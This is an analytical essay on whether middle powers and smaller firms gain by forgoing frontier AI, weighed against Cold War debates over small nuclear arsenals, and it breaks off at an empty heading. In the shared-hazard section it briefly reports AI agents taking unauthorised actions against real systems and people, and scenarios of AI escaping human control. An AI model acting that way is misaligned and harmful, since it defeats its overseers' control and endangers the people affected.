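# Whether Smaller States and Companies Gain by Not Building Frontier AI

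## The choice facing states and companies behind the leaders

Frontier AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few American companies build the most capable systems, a group of Chinese companies comes next, and most other states and developers use what those companies sell or publish. Every government and company outside the leading group has to decide whether to try to build a frontier system of its own. That decision depends on what the system would do for its owner, how much danger another frontier programme would add, and what the leaders might offer those who stay out. Strategists debated a similar question during the Cold War, when they disagreed about whether a middle power was safer with or without nuclear weapons.

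### Who leads and who trails

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American.

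How far the Chinese companies trail depends on the test. In March, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model's lead at 2.7%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index, mostly on private test material. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 on the new version, against 58 for the leading model at the time. The comparable gap on the previous version was 3 points. It is harder for developers to train a model for questions they have never seen, which is a reason to give the wider gap more weight, though the mix of tasks also changed.

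Hardware is heavily concentrated too. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of trackers and reports from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Only Google among them made one of the four top-ranked models, so owning many chips does not by itself make a company a leader. The leading developers also depend on Taiwan, which hosts none of them. One company there, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

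Counts of notable models show the same order, but less precisely. For 2025, The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's index, gave 50 American models and 30 Chinese. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) includes figures from South Korea's science ministry, which counted 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean.

A smaller actor is a state or developer that is not among the leaders in frontier AI, whatever its size in other respects. Japan is one, and so is a wealthy software company whose models rank low. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no leading frontier developer. To test whether a state hosts one, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, ask whether any company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing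 operations, the threshold in a 2025 Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below that threshold on outside estimates, so the two countries narrowly count as middle powers. A company that crossed the threshold today could still be far behind Anthropic.

### Five options

A smaller state or company can choose to build alone. South Korea is trying a version of this by putting public money into several competing domestic consortia. In Japan, a venture called Noetra, backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors for models that will run robots and factories. Neither effort amounts to a frontier programme yet. Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese ones, and Noetra would not be fully independent because its chips would remain exposed to American jurisdiction. The scale of spending is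 also daunting, with five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital equipment in 2026.

Building frontier AI jointly spreads the cost. *Capability club*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that the European Union pool money, chips and research with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, since none of them could probably afford to catch up alone. The difficulty is political. Brookings observes that even within the EU, governments still compete over where the computers will be, whose national champion will lead and who will pay.

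A cheaper course is to adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. No foreign government can easily switch off a copy that already runs on a state's own machines. Brookings describes the Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap, which weakens the commercial case for duplicating them. "Near" overstates their position on the October figures from Artificial Analysis, which put the best open-weight model 26 points behind the leader.

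Most smaller actors that want the best systems buy access to them, and an episode in June 2026 showed that they can lose that access suddenly. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order.

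Some analysts still regard adapting frontier AI as the best course. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting it to their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four ways to gain more control: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge by using systems from several countries. Chatham House's model of specialisation is the Dutch company ASML, the global leader in the photolithography machines needed to make chips.

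Finally, a smaller actor can avoid both building and using frontier systems. This removes the dependence, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal for a joint programme, expects states that limit their use of American or Chinese systems to fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. It presents this as a dilemma, because states that adopt those systems expose themselves to data theft, service restrictions and poor terms of trade.

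The options overlap, and a state may buy access while keeping an open-weight model in reserve. How much the choice matters depends on the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives, which Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call the frontier premium. If the premium is small, an open-weight model meets most of a state's needs. If it is large, a state loses more by being excluded from the best systems, and the country that hosts the leading developers has more reason to exclude it.

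### Forgoing and being unable to try

A state or company forgoes frontier AI when it could try to build a frontier system but chooses not to. It may still buy access to someone else's model or adapt one. A state that could not try to build one is not forgoing anything, and its experience is poor evidence on whether restraint is beneficial.

Many writers would put most middle powers in that category. Leicht, in *The Delhi Gap*, assumes that they cannot build frontier AI themselves, and presents this as the consensus among the frontier developers. Brookings makes the somewhat narrower claim that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole range from chips to applications. But a country can try to build frontier AI even if it is unlikely to succeed. South Korea or Japan could start a frontier programme and fall short, and a coalition might afford a programme that none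 of its members could afford alone. Staying out is therefore a real choice for them, as it is for a large technology company with chips to spare, but not for a poor country with no developers and few chips.

States and companies can forgo building frontier AI unconditionally, conditionally or collectively. Unconditional restraint holds whatever others do. Conditional restraint depends on getting something in return, such as access, protection or the same promise from others. For example, if a government stays out only while Washington guarantees it access, a cut-off like the one in June would release it from its commitment. Collective restraint means that a group agrees not to build, under common rules that usually include penalties for outsiders who do.

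### Shared hazard and decisive strategic advantage

A shared hazard is a danger from one actor's system that falls on everyone, including those who built nothing. Mild cases of AI systems acting outside their makers' control have already occurred. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. In the extreme case, AI powerful enough to dominate the world would escape human control. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that this would be irreversible and that humanity would face extinction or lasting disempowerment. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree widely about how likely this outcome is. Shared hazards do not require AI that powerful, however. Leicht told the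 podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that by default countries without frontier models of their own take on all the risks and very few of the benefits.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. Writers who expect one usually connect it with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An essay from the research organisation Forethought illustrates the scale of such a lead with the example of the United States producing 99% of world output, which is not meant as an estimate.

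Fear of such a lead is a strong motive for building, but building may not help. A state that spends heavily and still finishes far behind is poorer and just as exposed. It could instead ally itself with one superpower and hope that superpower wins, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the superpower reaches superintelligence first and keeps it under control.

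### What "regardless of what the leaders do" means

In game theory, a best reply is the choice that leaves an actor best off, given what the others do. A dominant choice is a best reply to everything the others might do, so an actor that has one doesn't need to guess their plans. In the table below, the leaders either keep building frontier AI or stop, and each cell shows the result for the smaller actor only. The numbers are illustrative.

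| | Leaders carry on | Leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller actor forgoes | −6 | 0 |
| Smaller actor builds | −8 | −1 |

The −6 is the shared hazard from the leaders' systems. Suppose a programme costs 3 and adds its own hazard, which is a loss of 1 to its builder. Suppose it also brings in 2 if the leaders carry on, because it must compete with better systems, and 3 if they stop. Building yields 2 − 3 − 1 − 6 = −8 in the left column and 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 in the right. Forgoing does better in both, so it is dominant. More generally, forgoing is dominant if, whatever the leaders do, the benefit of building is smaller than its cost plus the hazard it adds.

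The smaller actor faces the danger from the leaders' systems whether or not it builds its own, so that danger doesn't affect this comparison. It is therefore a reason to build only if the new system would reduce that danger or protect its owner.

The result is fragile. If a second-rate system protected its owner against being cut off, the benefit of building while the leaders carry on might be 5 rather than 2. The payoff would then be −5, and building would be the best reply to leaders who carry on. Alternatively, the left column could stay the same, but a latecomer might have no competitors once the leaders stopped. If the benefit of building in that case were 7, the payoff would rise from −1 to 3. Forgoing would then no longer be dominant, but it would still be the best reply for anyone who is sure that the leaders will carry on, which is enough for much of the practical debate.

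The table also holds the leaders' conduct fixed and includes no reward for restraint. A deal that offered access in exchange for restraint would raise the numbers in the top row. If a coalition persuaded the leaders to stop, its members would move from the left column to the right, and in this example each member that forgoes building would gain 6.

### The nuclear precedent

Nine states have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises five of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them to make any. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept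 international inspection of their civilian nuclear material, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. Of the other four states with nuclear weapons, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty combines collective and conditional restraint, because its non-nuclear members renounce nuclear weapons under common rules and receive promises in return. It does not include a security guarantee (a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one), though some members have one through alliances.

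### Four positions on frontier AI

Supporters of unconditional restraint hold that a smaller actor does better by staying out even if the leaders carry on, because the cost and danger of its own programme would outweigh the benefits. Supporters of conditional restraint, among them Forethought and Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, want smaller actors to leave frontier models to the leaders and use chips, data centres or diplomatic support to obtain access and protection. Those who want smaller actors to build frontier models, alone or jointly, reply that another government can withdraw access without even considering its allies. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) drew this lesson from the shutdown in June. Advocates of collective restraint want smaller actors to renounce frontier development together and use their combined weight to make the leaders stop too.

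## Cold War arguments about doing without nuclear weapons

All four positions had supporters during the Cold War, when the question was whether any country besides the United States and the Soviet Union should have nuclear weapons. Much of the public argument took place in Britain and France. Britain was the first of the second-rank powers to build the bomb, as Baylis points out in *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*. It tested one in 1952, and France followed in 1960. Both belonged to NATO, through which the United States had promised to defend Western Europe, so they had to ask what a small nuclear force of their own would add to that promise.

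### Would an ally risk its own cities?

For most of the 1950s the Soviet Union had few means of striking American cities, so the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on Europe at fairly low risk to itself. Long-range missiles ended that advantage. In Paris in 1961, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, told John F. Kennedy that each superpower could now destroy the other. De Gaulle concluded that the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he expected the same of the Soviet Union, and of France once it had the bomb.

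Kennedy replied that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were there so that any Soviet attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on America. He was still making this argument two years later, citing the 400,000 American troops in Europe as sufficient evidence of commitment, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*.

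He also turned de Gaulle's argument around, asking why West Germany should trust a French guarantee if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, so France would feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than America did to France's. But this is a difference of degree, and if states protect only themselves, every threatened state needs its own bomb. De Gaulle did not accept that conclusion. He told Kennedy that German nuclear weapons would do far more harm than good. His foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, made the same exception. In a conversation preserved by the National Security Archive, he said that France had to look to its own future but would never help the Germans make nuclear weapons.

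De Gaulle also had a domestic motive. He thought the French would not obey a government that had handed national defence to an American-led command, and he partly blamed that arrangement for a recent revolt by French generals. Even a credible American promise could not have met this objection.

### How a small force might deter a large one

The French admiral Raoul Castex argued in October 1945 that weak nations would have atomic bombs too, and that having fewer would matter little because each was so destructive. Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) treats his article as the origin of the French idea that the atom has an "equalising power". General Pierre Gallois developed this idea into the doctrine of proportional deterrence. Military Periscope, a defence reference service, defines the doctrine as the assumption that a small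 nuclear power can deter a larger one because even a few weapons cause so much damage. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* names Gallois as one of four strategists who shaped French thinking more than foreign analysts usually recognise.

A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let V be what an attacker would gain by conquering a country, D the damage that the country's weapons could do in return, and p the probability that they survive, reach their targets and are in the hands of a government willing to fire them. The attack does not pay if

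p × D > V.

Suppose conquering France is worth 10 to the Soviet Union and the destruction of several large Soviet cities would be a loss of 200. The Soviet Union is then deterred if the chance of French retaliation is above 5%. France did not need to match the Soviet arsenal, because conquering France was worth less to the Soviet Union than conquering the United States.

### McNamara's objections and Waltz's replies

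Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962 that limited nuclear capabilities operating independently were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent" (*McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, 1962).

He thought that p in the inequality was very low. A major power could counter a force that was small, inaccurate, or vulnerable on the ground or in the air. Firing such a force at a major power's cities would be close to suicide, because the reply would destroy the country that fired. Firing it at military targets would barely affect the war. He added that an enemy who believed the force might be fired independently would have a reason to destroy it first. A threat believable enough to deter would therefore also invite attack.

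McNamara was not a neutral judge, since he wanted all of the alliance's nuclear weapons under central control and insisted that the American contribution was neither obsolete nor dispensable. The fuller published text, *"No Cities" Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara* (1962), shows how much his case relied on the American guarantee. He told the allies that the United States had taken on NATO's nuclear defence on a global basis, and that it was as concerned about the Soviet forces aimed at Europe as about those aimed at America.

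The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view of small forces, arguing in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a disarming first strike is extremely hard to plan. The attacker must know how many warheads there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them before the strike lands. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American air force's Tactical Air Command would promise to destroy only 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A small nuclear state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others guess at the total.

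Waltz also thought that McNamara, in his point about suicide, should have considered the attacker rather than the victim. Retaliation might well be irrational once deterrence had failed, but an attacker could not count on its victim to be rational. Waltz tested this on China, which by a 1979 estimate had 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, 60 to 80 intermediate-range missiles and 80 obsolete bombers, many of them unreliable. Even so, he argued, no plausible gain from attacking China was worth the risk of losing several of the ten cities that held about a quarter of Soviet industry and of the Soviet urban population.

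This reply weakens de Gaulle's argument as well as McNamara's. If a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, a doubtful American promise may be enough, since D would be enormous. Waltz accepted this and called Western Europe's anxiety about American protection exaggerated. But a government may want retaliation to be more certain than it has to be to deter the enemy. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, later said that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured.

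### What staying in cost

Britain's experience supports McNamara's point about obsolescence. Baylis recounts that British bombers were becoming so vulnerable by 1960 that the government turned to Skybolt, an American missile that aircraft could launch from long range. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962. Britain then persuaded Kennedy to sell it Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and agreed in return to place its Polaris force under NATO, with a right to withdraw it when "supreme national interests" were at stake. Harold Wilson, who became Labour's leader in 1963, said the independent deterrent was neither independent nor a deterrent, but he kept it after winning the 1964 election.

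France refused the same missile, Polaris. Time reported that de Gaulle told his ministers France could not both accept Polaris and pursue its own programme, because French and American interests could diverge. France therefore kept its independence but had to pay for its own missiles and submarines.

Waltz answered concerns about obsolescence by arguing that missiles, unlike battleships, only have to survive an attack and do not have to fight newer versions of themselves. This argument works well for submarines, which are hard to find, but poorly for the bombers on which Britain first relied. Making a force survivable can be expensive even if the force ages slowly.

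The two sides compared the cost of nuclear weapons with different alternatives. In *Britain and the nuclear bombs*, the novelist J. B. Priestley (1957) compared having the bomb with not having it. He warned that each "ultimate weapon" gave way to another, and that keeping up could bankrupt Britain and end its welfare state. Waltz pointed out that without nuclear weapons some countries would have to compete with a stronger neighbour in tanks and troops, and that nuclear weapons could be cheaper and safer for them. Both can be right, because an island with a powerful ally has less need for a large army than a country with a hostile neighbour.

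Sharing the cost proved difficult. The Spectator (1965) judged a European deterrent out of the question because one advanced weapons system cost as much as a fairly large European country's entire budget. The United States had proposed a jointly owned and financed NATO fleet of 25 missile submarines with mixed-nationality crews, but British ministers thought it far too expensive, and the plan lapsed in 1966. Waltz doubted such schemes could ever work, because a decision to fire might be fatal to every member and only a national government could make it. He thought middle powers could become a great power only by merging.

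### Does each new nuclear state add danger?

Waltz claimed that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. He argued that states go to war when they expect to win with tolerable losses, and that before 1945 they often misjudged both. Nuclear weapons make the worst outcome obvious, so even bitter enemies become careful. He noted that general war had not broken out since 1945, and that people who predicted disaster were assuming new nuclear states would do what the old ones had never done. He wanted the spread to be slow because rapid changes in international conditions can be unsettling.

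The political scientist Scott Sagan opposed Kenneth Waltz in a book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. The publisher's summary reduces Waltz's position to "more may be better" and Sagan's to "more will be worse". Sagan worried that armed forces and governments are fallible organisations, so more nuclear states mean more chances of an accident or a miscalculation. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair because Waltz has to be right every time, while Sagan has to be right only once.

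The risk of an accidental nuclear explosion could grow with the number of nuclear states. Suppose that each state has a 0.1% chance a year of causing one, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one explosion in fifty years is then about 10% with two such states and about 36% with nine. Waltz would object to these assumptions. He thought that a small arsenal was easier to control than one of thousands of warheads, and that the presence of nuclear weapons made everyone more cautious, so the risk per state might be lower for newcomers. A few decades without an accidental explosion are compatible with either view, so they can't settle the matter.

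A small nuclear force could also pull an ally into war. Waltz wrote that Britain and France kept nuclear weapons partly as triggers for the American arsenal. If either fired first, the Soviet reply might leave Washington little choice but to join in. McNamara said that all the allies would find it intolerable for part of the alliance's strategic force to be launched alone. Waltz thought the chance of American involvement strengthened deterrence by adding to Moscow's uncertainty, but it also made any war that did start more likely to spread.

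### Unilateral renunciation in Britain

The British movement for giving up the bomb began with a quarrel inside the Labour Party. At its 1957 conference in Brighton, Aneurin Bevan, a hero of the party's left, argued against renouncing nuclear weapons. He said that doing so would send a British foreign minister "naked into the council chamber", and that small countries would turn to Washington or Moscow for protection if Britain no longer stood between the two. The Conservative prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also valued the bomb mainly for its diplomatic effect. Time quoted him in 1959 as saying that it made the United States give more weight to Britain's views.

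Priestley's essay, published in the *New Statesman* that November, was a reply to Bevan. He proposed that Britain, having shown it had the hydrogen bomb, should announce that it would give the bomb up and reject nuclear warfare in all circumstances. It would keep conventional forces to defend itself. He argued that the world had already divided into two camps when American bombers took over bases in East Anglia, and that Britain could not be both a dependent ally and an independent power. He also rejected the idea that the bomb gave Britain influence, because everyone knew that a crowded island that could never win a nuclear war was bluffing.

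He thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate attack. A drunk officer or a sleepy observer might start a war that no government wanted, and the risk grew as the weapons became more numerous and the machinery more complex. But most of those weapons were American and Soviet, so if Britain had given up its own, it would have removed only the British share of the danger, unless other countries followed.

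Priestley hoped that other countries would follow Britain's example. He wrote that Britain had little bargaining power, but that its example might have great force because no country able to make hydrogen bombs had yet decided against them. In an exchange in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Labour MP Frank Allaun warned that a dozen countries might have the bomb within ten years unless one nation set an example. The minister replied that a controlled ban on nuclear tests was the best first step. Britain kept its bomb, and a decade later there were still only five or six nuclear powers. Allaun's forecast was wrong, but this does not show that a British example would have had no effect.

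Priestley's essay and the letters it drew led to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded three months later with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as its first president. Time listed Russell among those who would give up the bomb even if no one else did. This was unconditional restraint, and it did not require American protection. Priestley accepted that Britain's alliance commitments would have to change wherever they involved nuclear war. Jo Grimond, the Liberal leader, also thought Britain could do without its own bomb, but he wanted the country to concentrate on conventional forces and rely on the United States for nuclear protection.

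### The non-nuclear club

By mid-1959 an election was approaching, and large trade unions were turning against the bomb. Hugh Gaitskell, Labour's leader, needed a policy that would satisfy them without committing Britain to disarm alone. He settled on a "non-nuclear club". *Policy on H-Bomb* (The Press, 1959), an agency report from London, listed the policy's four points. Britain would keep the bomb under present circumstances. A Labour government would suspend tests indefinitely. It would try to create a club in which every nation except the United States and the Soviet Union went without nuclear weapons. It would also honour its NATO obligations, while seeking tighter control over American bases in Britain.

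With the club, Gaitskell wanted other countries to commit themselves before Britain gave anything up, whereas Priestley had wanted Britain to disarm first and hoped that others would follow. Only three countries had nuclear weapons at the time, so Britain would have been the only member to give up an existing arsenal, while the others gave up the option of building one. In exchange, Britain would have had some assurance that France, China and perhaps Egypt would not acquire nuclear weapons. The plan also provided for inspection, which unilateral disarmament did not need.

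The proposal's weakness was that one determined outsider could block it. France was preparing its first test, and China had nuclear ambitions too. The club offered neither of them protection in place of the weapon, and it would have left France with the reliance on America that de Gaulle wanted to end. Time noted that this was convenient for Labour, which could express distaste for nuclear weapons without really committing Britain to giving them up, since the countries whose agreement was required seemed unwilling to join.

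Labour did find some support abroad. At its Hamburg congress on 18 July, the Socialist International, a federation of left-wing parties, urged immediate consideration of the plan. According to The Press' *Labour Atom Policy* (1959), Gaitskell had expected trouble from the French Socialists, but they instead brought their own plan for a two-year halt to nuclear tests. A halt to tests was a considerably smaller commitment than a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

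On 27 July a Conservative MP asked in the Commons how many governments, apart from the American and Soviet ones, had officially told Britain that they would permanently renounce nuclear weapons if Britain did. John Profumo, the minister answering for the Foreign Office, replied, "None, Sir." Bevan retorted that very large numbers of people abroad had adopted the idea and that their governments would follow. Profumo said that few people even in the Labour Party seemed to support it (Hansard 1959).

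His answer is weaker evidence than it sounds. The offer came from the opposition and the British government was against it, so other governments had no reason to reply officially. But nothing suggests that France would have accepted a formal offer. Labour lost the election in October, so it could not make one before France tested its bomb the following February.

The club had also failed to unite the party. Labour's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960, and Gaitskell had the decision reversed in 1961. Wilson's government later took part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required much less of Britain than Gaitskell's club would have, because the treaty allowed Britain to keep its weapons.

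### Sweden

Sweden could probably have built a bomb and chose not to. It had uranium in its own shale, a strong engineering industry and combat aircraft of its own design. It was neutral, so it had no formal security guarantee from the United States. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. A state-backed company founded in 1947 planned heavy-water reactors that would run on Swedish natural uranium. These reactors produce plutonium, and using domestic fuel would have avoided the conditions that foreign suppliers imposed.

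The supreme commander of the Swedish armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. Planners mainly had in mind short-range battlefield weapons, perhaps a hundred, for use against an invasion. If an enemy had to gather ships and troops at a few landing places, a small number of bombs could destroy them. This purpose was more modest than Gallois's, since it did not rely on threatening Soviet cities.

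Opponents replied that the weapons would make Sweden a nuclear target in a war it might otherwise avoid. They also thought Sweden would lose its standing as an advocate of disarmament. Foreign minister Östen Undén and the Social Democratic women's organisation led the opposition inside the governing party, which was badly split. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had at first leaned towards acquiring the bomb.

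The Swedish government postponed the decision on whether to build nuclear weapons. From the late 1950s it authorised "protection research", whose stated purpose was to learn how to defend the country against nuclear attack. Some of that research was also useful for designing a weapon. The delay kept the governing party together and left Sweden free to build one later.

The case for building a Swedish bomb then weakened. A nuclear programme would have competed with new aircraft for the defence budget, and many officers came to prefer the aircraft. The United States declined to help with a bomb but offered civilian reactor technology and fuel on condition that Sweden used them peacefully. By the mid-1960s the armed forces had stopped asking for nuclear weapons. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

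Although Sweden was neutral, its planners did not expect to fight alone, so it is not a clear case of restraint without protection. They expected a Soviet attack to come as part of a wider European war, in which NATO would tie down most Soviet forces and have its own reasons to keep Sweden out of Soviet hands. In 1994 a Swedish government commission described secret preparations in the 1950s and 1960s for receiving Western military help. We cannot know whether Sweden would have declined the bomb without expecting such help. The cost to the air force and the risk of becoming a target would still have counted against the bomb, but Sweden would have had much more reason to fear invasion.

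### Schelling on ability and choice

For several years Sweden had what strategists call latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having done so. The American economist Thomas Schelling thought that many countries would reach this position. His paper "Who Will Have the Bomb?" appeared in 1976, two years after India had exploded a nuclear device and described it as peaceful. Nuclear power stations were spreading plutonium and trained engineers around the world, so he expected the line between having and not having the bomb to blur. The important questions would be how soon a country could have a weapon if it decided to, and what would make it decide. He thought that denying countries the technology would work less and less well, and that policy would have to give them reasons not to want the weapons.

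Schelling also doubted that a bomb would be easy to use for political gain. In a passage on terrorist groups, reproduced in *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, he reasoned that any organisation disciplined enough to build one would have time to think carefully about what to do with it. It might find the threat enormous but diplomatically awkward to use. Waltz later made a similar point about states. He argued that nuclear blackmail may have worked for the United States in 1946, when it was the only nuclear power, and in 1953, after a long war in Korea, but that in most other circumstances nobody would believe the threat.

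If both are right, a bomb gives a small state little except protection against attack, so a state with no reason to fear attack loses little by going without one. A latent state can reconsider if it comes to fear attack, but building a bomb in a crisis takes months or years, and an enemy that notices may strike before it is finished.

### Which arguments depend on a superpower's protection

The arguments can be sorted by asking what becomes of each when no superpower protects the state that is deciding.

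| Argument | Without a superpower's protection |
|---|---|
| A small force costs too much | Still holds, though the state gives up more security by going without |
| It ages quickly | Still holds, less so for submarines than for bombers |
| It adds to the risk of accidents | Still holds |
| It invites a first strike | Holds more strongly, because no ally's arsenal shields the programme |
| Using it would be suicide | Still holds if McNamara is right about how attackers reason |
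| It could drag an ally into war | Falls away |
| A superpower's arsenal makes it unnecessary | Falls away |
| Giving it up may persuade others | Unaffected, since it depends on whether others follow |
| No ally will risk its cities for another country | The doubt becomes a certainty, which strengthens the case for building |

Waltz observed that the Soviet Union could hardly have destroyed the early British and French forces in a first strike, because America's arsenal protected both countries. China had no such protection, and both superpowers considered striking its nuclear programme. A state without protection therefore has the most to gain from a finished deterrent, but also runs the greatest risk of attack while building one.

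The table leaves out the danger of a war between the superpowers, which Britain faced with or without its own bomb. Priestley believed that giving up the bomb might make such a war less likely. McNamara claimed that a small nuclear force attracts attack, which suggests that giving it up would also have made Britain less of a target, although Britain would have remained one while it hosted many American bases.

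Most people who argued against national bombs did not have to rely on the independent arguments alone. McNamara and Grimond assumed American protection outright, and Gaitskell's club would have left Britain in NATO. Priestley came closest to a case that would hold whatever the superpowers did. He admitted that Britain would have no deterrent to a nuclear threat, but thought the risk was worth taking.

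## The case for abstaining whatever the leaders do

The case for abstaining even if the leaders keep building is that a frontier AI programme would benefit its owner less than enough to justify its cost and the danger it adds. Four arguments support this: a serious attempt is expensive and will probably fail, the money would earn more elsewhere, a rushed programme endangers its own country, and rivals might sabotage a programme that came close to success.

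### The price of a serious attempt

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht imagines a group of middle powers building a frontier developer together. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than he thinks any single government could fund. He calls his figures guesses and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
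| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | $3 billion |

The money in the first row would buy about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. The chips and their data centres would need 5–6 gigawatts, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. The staff would be perhaps seven founders on packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other employees. Some of the staff budget would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving American companies.

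Much lower figures usually cover only the training of a single model. ICTworks, a blog about technology in poorer countries, cites more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. *Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates of $5–15 billion for each of the largest models of early 2026. Leicht's total also includes the many experiments a developer has to run and the computing power it has to supply to the AI agents that do much of its programming.

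Leicht's total of $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year. If Germany paid for the programme alone, it would spend about a fifth of its federal budget, which is a little over €500 billion a year. The federal AI package that Chatham House describes for Germany is worth €5 billion, about a hundredth of Leicht's total. According to Brookings, private investment in AI in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and no coalition of middle powers could match American spending.

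### Reasons to expect failure

Money would not guarantee success, because the frontier keeps moving. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that the most ambitious middle-power projects aim at the computing capacity America had a year earlier. Chatham House says that the electrical power required to train frontier models doubles every year. At that rate, a country that took two years to build an adequate power supply would need four times as much by the time it finished.

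The United States could also refuse to sell the chips. The leaders use their own best models to speed up their research, while a newcomer would have to rent models from companies with little reason to help it. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht expects that, if all went well, the project would produce a frontier system about two years after launch. That system would stay competitive for about three months, so the project would need a business or further subsidies to pay for its successors.

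A smaller attempt can also do harm, because its failure can stay hidden. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion is reluctant to admit the mistake and waits another year. It may also push its offices to use the product. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting logging into a domestic video-call system before giving up and using the telephone.

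These are reasons to think an attempt would be futile, and they would lose their force if catching up became easier. China's record already suggests that a country need not match American spending to come second. Brookings puts Chinese private investment in AI in 2025 at $12.4 billion, less than a twentieth of the American figure, though this leaves out much state-directed funding. Some governments could also afford $500 billion if they acted together. Leicht compares that sum with special debt packages that Germany has taken on before, and thinks political will is scarcer than money.

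Technical progress could also lower the price. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects better algorithms and hardware eventually to make large data centres unnecessary for going beyond the current frontier. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability halved every year, a level that costs $500 billion today would cost about $16 billion in five years. But the leaders would benefit from the same improvements and would probably have advanced further by then. Falling costs would therefore let a latecomer match today's best systems, but it would catch up with the leaders only if their progress slowed, so the futility argument is weakest if AI reaches a plateau.

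### Better uses of the same money

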